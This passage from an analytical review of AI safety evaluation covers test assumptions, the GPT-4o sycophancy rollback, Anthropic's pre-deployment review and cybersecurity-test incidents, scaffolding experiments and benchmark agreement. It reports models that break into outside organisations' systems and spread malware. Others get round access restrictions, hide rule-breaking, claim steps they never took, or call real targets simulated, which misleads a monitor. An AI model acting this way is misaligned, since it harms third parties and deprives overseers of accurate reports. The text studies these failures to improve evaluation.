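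The second study concerns a medical system. Bengio and colleagues report that models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions". *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) appears to describe the same study, but its 306,965 interactions took place before real-world deployment. Clinicians tried out the system and flagged safety concerns, and its safety improved over four versions. The paper presents this as evidence that large-scale testing can ensure safety. That claim goes too far, but the study is better evidence that testing should be realistic than that tests can't predict behaviour after deployment.

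Bengio and colleagues' warning that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low is better supported. The results of red-teaming, in which people or software look for a model's weaknesses, depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use.

### What has to be true for a pass to show safety

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the sceptical argument in two papers in 2024. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they list assumptions that developers make when they treat a failure to perform dangerous tasks as evidence that a model is safe:

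- The testers have considered every important route to harm.
- Any model that could cause the harm could also do the test task. Otherwise, a model might fail the test and cause the harm another way.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Forecasting the abilities of future models requires further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear before dangerous abilities do, and early enough for someone to notice and act. Barnett and Thiergart also pointed out that forecasters had no track record. They proposed that regulators make developers state and justify each assumption, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

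Their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), makes the same point as Kaur, that failing a test doesn't prove inability. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart were more pessimistic about measuring the propensities that would determine how an autonomous system used its abilities, especially in novel situations. They wrote that researchers lacked even theoretical approaches for doing so.

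Researchers have since gathered evidence on several of these assumptions. The assumption that tests show a model's full ability still looks doubtful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in outside hacking tests, the model's performance kept improving as it processed more text, up to the limit. The testers therefore treated their results as minimum estimates of its ability.

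According to the same card, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a more formal version of the task. Opus 4.6's two successes were a warning of this large improvement, but they came only one leading model before it.

Williams and colleagues have begun to build a track record for rates of misbehaviour, but not for the dangerous abilities that Barnett and Thiergart meant. The Williams results show that developers can measure some propensities in situations that resemble past traffic. Measuring them in novel situations is still harder, and three cases show how developers' tests can miss serious misbehaviour.

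### GPT-4o and sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff also tried the model, and an A/B test compared the reactions of a small number of users who were given the new version with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something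 was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

None of the tests used for the launch decision tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. People in the A/B test were using ChatGPT for their own purposes, so the failure came from measuring the wrong thing rather than from an unusual situation. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help judge the result, which would tend to favour a model that had learned to please people.

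OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. A simulation using past conversations might have revealed the change if someone had counted sycophantic replies or noticed them in an open-ended audit. The case is therefore stronger evidence that developers can overlook a behaviour than that they couldn't have predicted it. But OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so tests built from older conversations could have underestimated how much harm a sycophantic model might do.

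### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic usually let staff start using a new model once tests during training looked acceptable. Because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team checked whether the model might act against the company's interests.

The team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, another AI model ran simulated interactions to look for bad behaviour. The team repeated this assessment with a version of Mythos Preview altered to suppress its awareness of being tested. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team also replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding work, much as in deployment simulation.

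The evaluators found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, though the model sometimes claimed to have taken steps it hadn't. They recommended going ahead with internal use, which began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In some, the model got round access restrictions or published internal material against a user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one job and it stopped similar jobs belonging to everyone else. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

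Anthropic acknowledges that the most concerning behaviours "were not caught by this window" and gives several reasons. The automated auditor had trouble faking very long working sessions, and the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them would have taken a large number of transcripts. Because only a few testers had access, the model faced less varied work than it later would, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

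Another reason is that people use a better model differently. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure the company had, yet Anthropic thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Because Mythos Preview seemed reliable, staff gave it more access and checked on it less often. Good behaviour in tests can lead people to use a model in situations that neither the tests nor old conversations covered.

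However, the review's main conclusion still stands. Anthropic still attributes the incidents to reckless attempts to finish assigned tasks, not to hidden goals. The review was meant as a coarse check for the most acute dangers and did not forecast how often the model would misbehave. Monitoring of internal use then revealed what the review had missed, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response. Anthropic considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it with more tests inside the software its agents actually use.

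### Four incidents during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reported a similar problem. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, which the first search had missed.

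All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company. The model had to find a piece of secret data on a fictional target's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions didn't limit where it could search. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
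|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described the environment as simulated despite strong evidence against this |
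| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped when it recognised its mistake |

At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, the company thought this reasoning was biased. The models tended to dismiss evidence that would have required them to stop, and recklessly pursued their tasks. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the most worrying case.

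Anthropic audits its models' alignment before release, but it had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present. It has since added such tests.

The exercises were part of Anthropic's regular pre-release testing. One of the incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A hacking exercise measures ability by whether the model finds the hidden data, so its score can leave out reckless behaviour along the way. The incidents were therefore partly a failure to examine test records and partly a failure to predict what would happen outside the test.

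After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic expanded its search to roughly 481 million transcripts from security tests, training and other internal work. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is some reassurance that there were no other serious breakouts onto the internet, but the search wasn't designed to find every kind of severe misbehaviour.

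A model used as a reviewer can also be misled by what it reads. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the written claims that the target was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. The larger search found the Mythos 5 incident, but similar reasoning might have hidden others. Dividing seven runs by 481 million also doesn't give a useful estimate of risk, because most of the transcripts probably never put a model in a comparable situation.

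### Why Anthropic thinks predictive tests are hard to build

Anthropic says in its assessment that building tests that reliably reveal every failure before deployment is an unsolved problem, mainly because a model might misbehave under a vast range of conditions. It plans to include more of these conditions in its audits, such as tasks that are impossible as described, sessions lasting thousands of turns and groups of agents working together. These additions would broaden the tests, but testers still have to decide what to add.

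Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as models improve. A more capable model may be better at recognising a test and behaving well only while it lasts, or at evading the systems that monitor it. Its actions may also become too sophisticated for testers to simulate. Anthropic has therefore supplemented its audits with monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its isolated environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

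Anthropic's choice of which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release illustrates a different difficulty. One version had practised on some impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other had not, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions to users. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but by no more than Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable.

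Anthropic now thinks that removing the impossible tasks was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. If so, the tests correctly identified the worse version but didn't show how much the difference could matter in a situation they didn't include.

### Whether a few failures refute a forecast

A forecast of how often common misbehaviour occurs can be accurate even if it misses a rare disaster. Suppose that a is the misbehaviour rate in situations like those in the test, b is the rate in all other situations, and u is the share of use that falls into those other situations. The overall rate is then:

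r = (1 − u)a + ub

A test built from past use estimates how often a model causes severe harm in familiar situations. Suppose, for example, that this rate is 10 in 100,000, that one response in a million comes from an untested situation, and that the model causes severe harm in 80 per cent of those cases. The overall rate would be about 10.08 in 100,000, so a forecast of 10 would be less than 1 per cent too low. But at ten million responses a day, untested situations would produce eight severe failures daily, compared with about 1,000 in familiar situations. If each of the eight did more than about 125 times as much harm as a failure in a familiar situation, they would account for most of the total harm.

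The Claude incidents show that models can behave very badly in some untested situations. They provide almost no evidence about a, so they don't refute the kind of forecast that Williams and colleagues make. An accurate estimate of a also provides little evidence about b or u. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often conditions like those in the incidents arise in deployment.

There are good reasons to expect such incidents to be rare. The models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack exercise and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It tested the classifiers that protect some of its released models on the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three, so a customer would have had to get past them first.

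But "unlikely in ordinary use" is also a prediction about situations that Anthropic has only partly tested. Staff were using Mythos Preview for ordinary work when many of its incidents occurred, and in Anthropic's later simulations, models crossed boundaries in coding tasks unrelated to hacking. The behaviour in these cases was less severe than in the worst of the four incidents, but it suggests that a model can act recklessly without being told to attack something.

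These cases also cannot show how often safety tests fail. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote detailed accounts because something had gone wrong, and companies rarely investigate a launch as closely when it goes as expected. Estimating the failure rate would require following up every model that passed, including those that caused no trouble.

### Whether milder behaviour should have been a warning

Anthropic had seen both biased reasoning and recklessness before. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified taking part in price-fixing in a simulated business, despite earlier calling the practice unethical. Mythos Preview had searched for login details it wasn't supposed to use. Anthropic therefore regards the four incidents as more severe cases of known problems. Its tests had shown what kinds of misbehaviour to expect but not how serious it could become.

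Counting mild cases may not have identified Mythos 5 as unusually dangerous. When Anthropic later checked training records, it found mild biased reasoning in about 2.0 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes late in training. This was the lowest rate among the five models compared, and the highest was 2.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because the training tasks differed between models, but it gives no sign that Mythos 5 would behave worse than the others.

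Anthropic also looked for risky or dishonest acts that a model justified by calling its environment simulated, which was closer to what happened in the incident. In certain computer tasks, the rate late in training was 0.14 per cent for Mythos 5, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 per cent for three earlier models. Opus 5 had an even higher rate, 0.21 per cent, but behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's later tests, so the rate might not have been a useful warning. Anthropic wasn't tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it didn't have this comparison when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release.

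The problems with the audits were a clearer warning than the behaviour itself. In April, Anthropic reported that its automated audits had trouble reproducing long sessions on computers connected to a network, and that this had hidden how reckless Mythos Preview was. The four incidents also involved long sessions with network access. In September, Anthropic was still adapting its tests to cover sessions that long.

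## The case that a score describes a model in a setting, not the model alone

A third view is that a safety score describes a model in a particular setting, and that the same weights may behave differently in another. If so, it isn't surprising that Claude models could do well in Anthropic's audits and badly in some hacking exercises.

Few researchers would dispute the modest version of this view, that a developer should publish the setting along with the score. A bolder version holds that a model has no general misbehaviour rate at all, only a rate for each use. The choice between them depends on how behaviour varies. If p(m, s) is the misbehaviour rate of model m in setting s, one can always split it into four parts:

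p(m, s) = μ + α_m + β_s + γ_ms

Here μ is the average over all models and settings, α is the model's average minus μ, and β is the setting's average minus μ. The remainder, γ, is specific to that model in that setting. If γ were always zero, a harder setting would make every model worse by the same amount. A developer could then measure β once and apply it to every later model, and the safest model in the test would be the safest everywhere, but neither holds when γ is large.

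### Where the variation comes from

Some variation in scores comes from chance rather than the setting. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The prompts in a test are also only a sample of the possible ones. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated that with 500 prompts per condition and a safe rate of 90 per cent, a test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of about 5.8 percentage points. Collecting more responses reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't account for differences between settings if the extra responses all come from the same one.

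Wording and layout can affect a model's score. Gringras cites experiments in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by between 13 and 75 per cent. The answer format matters too, since choosing from a list is a different task from writing an answer. A scaffold determines what text the model receives, how often it is called and which tools it has. The user population can also make a difference. In IatroBench, a study Gringras also cites, five models gave less information about the same clinical case when a patient asked than when a physician did. A deployed model's setting also changes over time as people find new uses for the model and the company updates its instructions.

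These sources overlap in practice. A scaffold may reword a question, and a company that starts selling to hospitals changes both its users and its instructions at once. Separating their effects requires an experiment that varies one source and holds the others fixed.

### The same questions in four configurations

Gringras tested six leading models, as they stood in February 2026, on four groups of questions:

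- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages that might tempt a model to rely on a social stereotype
- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions
- 500 multiple-choice questions on sycophancy, in which a user reveals an opinion or identity and asks for the model's view
- XSTest and OR-Bench, with 375 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse

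Each model answered the questions in four configurations. In the direct configuration, it received the question and replied once. In ReAct, it could repeatedly reason, use a simple tool such as a calculator and read the result before answering. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise. Map-reduce split the question into smaller ones, had separate copies of the model answer them and combined the results. Gringras registered most of the plan in advance and analysed 60,112 responses.

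The table gives the share of safe responses in the direct configuration, then the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
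| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All responses | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras converts these changes into a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. In a drug trial, it is the number of patients who would have to take the drug for one more of them to suffer a given side effect. It equals one divided by the increase in risk:

NNH = 1 / (risk with the scaffold − risk without it)

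Map-reduce raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. The number of questions per extra unsafe response, called the number needed to harm, was 133 for ReAct and 119 for the multi-agent configuration.

The overall figure of 14 for map-reduce depends on the mix of questions. The figure was 5 on TruthfulQA and 12 on BBQ, while scores on XSTest and OR-Bench improved by 8.4 points. TruthfulQA and BBQ supplied most of the questions. If the four groups had counted equally, the overall figure would have been about 21. An "unsafe" response could also be just a wrong answer about a popular myth, so the figure doesn't mean that one conversation in 14 would hurt somebody.

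The averages also hide large values of γ. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points. But the share of answers that resisted sycophancy fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent for Llama 4, so using the effect on one model to predict the effect on the other would have given the wrong direction. Over all the questions, Llama 4 went from last to second among the five models with complete data. But Opus came first in every configuration, so the direct test did identify the best of the five.

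### Answer format or scaffold?

Much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from the answer format. Three of the four groups of questions are multiple-choice, and the copies that answered the smaller questions were almost never given the options. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras recorded, options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 smaller ones. The copy that combined the results had the full question, but it worked from partial answers written without the options.

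Gringras tested this explanation by restoring the options on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA and adding an instruction to consider them. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 with map-reduce. Restoring the options brought it back to 186, recovering 91 per cent of the loss. The recovery was 66 per cent for DeepSeek, 63 per cent for Mistral, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The added instruction may also have helped, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much the missing options mattered.

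A separate experiment varied the format and the scaffold independently. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. In each format, they answered both in a single call and with a gentler scaffold, which showed the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers.

| | Multiple choice | Own words |
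|---|---|---|
| Single call | 70.2% | 76.6% |
| Scaffold that keeps the whole question | 70.2% | 76.1% |

Adding this scaffold changed the score by at most half a point, whereas switching the answer format changed it by about six. Scores were higher when the models answered in their own words than in multiple choice by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ, but lower by 9.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model that best resisted sycophancy was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 when the models wrote their own answers.

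However, software read off the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the written ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gap. Gringras found that the choice of grader mattered on XSTest and OR-Bench, where detecting refusals by keyword, instead of with a model as judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Gringras also reports that the scaffold explained 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5 per cent figure is a poor guide to risk, because each outcome is either safe or unsafe and most of the variation comes from which questions a model gets wrong. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points below the direct configuration, yet the differences between the four averages account for less than half a per cent of the variation in outcomes. A combined safety score had an estimated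 reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.88, so the study can't establish whether such a score is useless or very good.

### What the experiment can show about real agents

The small effect of ReAct is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The loop continued only if the model called a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the recorded cases. In the rest, ReAct was a single call to the model with extra instructions. ReAct's three tools couldn't search the web or change a file, so the result has little bearing on agents that run for hours on a network.

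Not every version of map-reduce has such a large effect either. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lowered it by only 4 points, or two questions. The LangChain version also showed each worker the original question. Since "map-reduce" covers both designs, a useful description of a setting has to include what text reaches the model at each step.

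The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than the number of calls. Gringras built three scaffolds that each made four calls and differed only in their instructions about what to check. With the mildest instructions, accuracy on BBQ changed by less than 4 points for every model. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, it fell by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from models replying more often that the answer was unknown when the passage did give it. The aggressive check for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 18.7 points.

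Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which might have favoured that model. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus. A more serious limit is that the study covers only bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, so it has no direct evidence on whether a scaffold would change a model's willingness to deceive people or attack computers.

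### Changes from week to week

A setting can change even when a developer releases nothing new. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly misbehaviour rates while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were each in use with the changes from one model to the next. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

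Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI updated its system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, and made other adjustments during these deployments. Some of the weekly variation may be due to these changes, so it does not show that users usually affect a model's behaviour more than its weights do.

Chance is probably another cause. The sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations covers a little over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if evenly spread. Disallowed help with self-harm occurred in about 5 replies per 100,000, which would mean one or two cases a week. A count that small can easily double or halve by chance. Fabricated facts, at about 268 per 100,000, would give about 70 cases a week, enough for a large change to be noticeable.

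The rate of a behaviour in production can change over time even if the model doesn't, so it should be reported with the dates it covers. A developer who compares a new model's first two weeks with the old model's whole run may attribute a change to the new model that would have happened anyway. Running both models on conversations from the same weeks avoids this problem.

### A formula for propensity

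If behaviour changes with the setting in a regular way, a developer could learn the pattern instead of testing every case. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a formula for such a pattern, based on the limits that each task sets on a propensity. In one of its examples, an AI system has to choose the pot with more money but has a preference for red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the same slight preference does no damage. The model is unchanged, but the second task tolerates a wider range. The formula is:

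P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the task's lower and upper limits, and a sets how sharply success falls off near them. The factor A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The first σ term approaches zero when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much.

In another example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, and the task's limits on a scale of risk aversion are −3 and 1. When the parameter a is 1.65, a model midway between those limits, at −1, is certain to succeed. A model at the upper limit succeeds about 54 per cent of the time, and an extremely cautious model, at 3, succeeds about 4 per cent of the time.

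To estimate θ, the researchers gave 12 models about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities, so that mistakes would reflect preferences more than inability. They found the value of θ that best fitted each model's right and wrong answers, then repeated this with seven system prompts that pushed the model towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the estimate followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9, so θ also describes a model in a setting. Some models were harder to push, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, for which the correlation on introversion was only 0.12.

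The researchers also tested whether information about propensities helps predict results on new tasks. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. Some classifiers used only ratings of the abilities a question required, and others also used ratings of the propensities it called for. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

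Adding propensities raised AUROC by an average of 0.019 (p = 0.0068) on benchmarks left out of the training data, and it helped for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks in the training data, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

A gain of 0.019 is small, but it is encouraging because it appeared on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. The gain supports the formula only indirectly, because the classifiers used ratings of the questions rather than the models' measured values of θ. The classifiers also predicted correct answers, not harmful acts. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but they haven't tested this yet.

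### Traits, situations and averages

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies of behaviour in different situations and found that correlations rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40. Knowing that someone was punctual at work, for example, might reveal little about whether they would pay a bill on time. Mischel concluded that the evidence didn't support treating personality traits as broad dispositions.

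Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, report that Epstein studied several kinds of behaviour in 1979 and found that reliability rose as he averaged more occasions. A standard formula in psychometrics shows how large this effect can be. If single occasions correlate at r, then averages of k occasions correlate at:

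R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When single occasions correlate at 0.3, averages of 10 occasions correlate at 0.81, and averages of 30 at 0.93. The same reasoning could support a general safety score. A model's average over thousands of prompts may be a good guide to its average over thousands more, even if its response to one prompt is a poor guide to the next.

But the formula holds only if all the occasions come from the same pool. Diener and Larsen distinguish stability over time from consistency across situations, and averaging can produce stability without consistency. Critics of Epstein's argument pointed out that a person may behave the same way from week to week because they keep returning to the same situations. Similarly, a test of 10,000 multiple-choice questions can measure very reliably how a model answers such questions and still be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

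An average can still be useful when behaviour varies a lot. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which Fleeson and Gallagher repeatedly asked people how they had behaved in the previous half hour. Behaviour varied more within one person than between people, yet a person's trait level still predicted their average behaviour, and even their behaviour at random moments. OpenAI's weekly data could fit the same pattern, with each model's rate varying a good deal around a different average.

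Mischel (2004) argues that personality appears in stable patterns of variation across situations. Someone might reliably be talkative with friends and silent in meetings, so their average talkativeness would describe neither situation. The opposite effects of map-reduce on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 might be such patterns, but they would need to recur with new questions and similar scaffolds.

### Sampling settings or modelling them

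One objection to tying scores to settings is that a score would then predict nothing about untested settings. Every new customer, tool or instruction creates another one. Five system prompts, four scaffolds, ten sets of tools and twenty groups of users make 4,000 combinations, and testing each with 500 prompts would take two million responses per model. Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately. That is reasonable for a company with a few products, but a model developer can't do it for all the software its customers build.

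A developer doesn't have to test every setting to learn about the average, though. Suppose that it picks k settings at random, weighted by how much people use them, and collects n responses in each. If τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between settings and p is the average rate, the typical error of the estimate is roughly:

√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn))

Suppose that p is 25 per cent and τ is 8 percentage points. A developer that collects 5,000 responses in one setting will typically be off by about 8 points, almost entirely because of the choice of setting. If it spreads the same 5,000 responses over ten settings, the typical error falls to about 2.6 points. Developers could therefore make many safety tests much more informative with little extra effort.

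Deployment simulation already samples settings in this way, since each past conversation has its own instructions and user. But the main study by Williams and colleagues excluded third-party software that calls OpenAI's models, where much of the variety in scaffolds would be. An average is also a poor guide for a particular customer, whose true rate in the example could easily be 10 points higher or lower. A developer should therefore publish the spread between settings as well.

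Random sampling can't cover a setting that doesn't exist yet. To predict behaviour there, a developer needs to know why behaviour changes, and Gringras's data on sycophancy suggest how it might find out. When map-reduce split a question into smaller ones for Opus 4.6, the smaller questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of cases. Opus resisted sycophancy in 18.7 per cent of those cases and in 46.0 per cent of the others, close to its direct score of 49.0 per cent. For Llama 4, whose score improved, the smaller questions repeated the user's views in only about a quarter of cases.

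This suggests that developers of new scaffolds should keep the user's opinions out of the smaller questions. But Gringras found the pattern after seeing the results, and the questions in which opinions carried over may have been harder to begin with. A more convincing test would use this rule to predict how much a new scaffold will change each model's score, and register the predictions in advance.

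## Do different safety tests rank models the same way?

If some models are generally safer than others, safety tests written by different people should rank them in roughly the same order. A model that did well in one good test would then probably do well in others and in real use. People who think a score describes a model in a particular setting expect the order to change from test to test, because they think γ is large in the formula that splits up misbehaviour rates. Agreement alone wouldn't reassure the sceptics, since two tests can leave out the same dangerous situation. Deployment simulation depends less on whether tests agree, because it samples the situations of interest directly and doesn't rely on safety carrying over from one kind of situation to another.

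Researchers often measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average.

### Ordinary chat and an audit for serious misconduct

The best evidence of agreement comes from two very different tests. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of behaviours to look for.

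They compared the resulting ranking with results from Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates a scenario over several turns and tries to draw out serious misconduct from the model being tested, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. A separate judge model scores the transcript. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each put every model through 181 scenarios, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts for each model.

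Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both. These figures are consistent with one model ranking two places higher or lower in one set than in the other, with the other ten in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and are unsure which is right. The WildChat ranking may reflect a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what models do when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect failings that are also common in ordinary chat, such as making things up or going along with requests too readily. The second explanation seems more likely to me. Serious misconduct would rarely appear in 10,000 ordinary replies, so common failings must account for most of the WildChat ranking. Those failings may still be a sign of worse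 behaviour, but an overall Petri score can't show whether they are. A better check would compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for the most serious behaviours.

The models' ages could also explain much of the agreement. Anthropic found that newer generations did better on most of Petri's measures, and Sheahan and Carroll saw a similar trend on WildChat. If newer models do better on two tests, both tests will rank models from several generations in much the same order. They might still rank models released in the same month differently, and those are the models a customer usually needs to compare.

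An OpenAI judge might also favour OpenAI's models, since it follows similar policies. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat analysis with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference. The match with Petri is more reassuring, because a WildChat judge that strongly favoured OpenAI's models should have produced a different ranking from Petri's, unless Petri's judges had the same bias.

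### A general factor within one benchmark

If models have a common trait, their scores on different behaviours should also correlate. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from sycophancy to long-term sabotage. Models that did well on one behaviour generally did well on the others. About 95 per cent of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and a single statistical factor accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation in scores. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict its performance on untested behaviours.

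The result is evidence of a common factor, but the test itself may have produced part of that factor. One model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded every response, so a bias toward a particular style of answer could raise a model's scores on many behaviours at once. Petrova and Burden compared its grades on 50 scenarios with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.84. However, the human raters and Claude often gave different reasons for their scores, and the specific failures they identified overlapped at only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers may also train against many of these behaviours together, which would make the scores rise together without a single underlying trait.

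### Agent-safety tests that disagree

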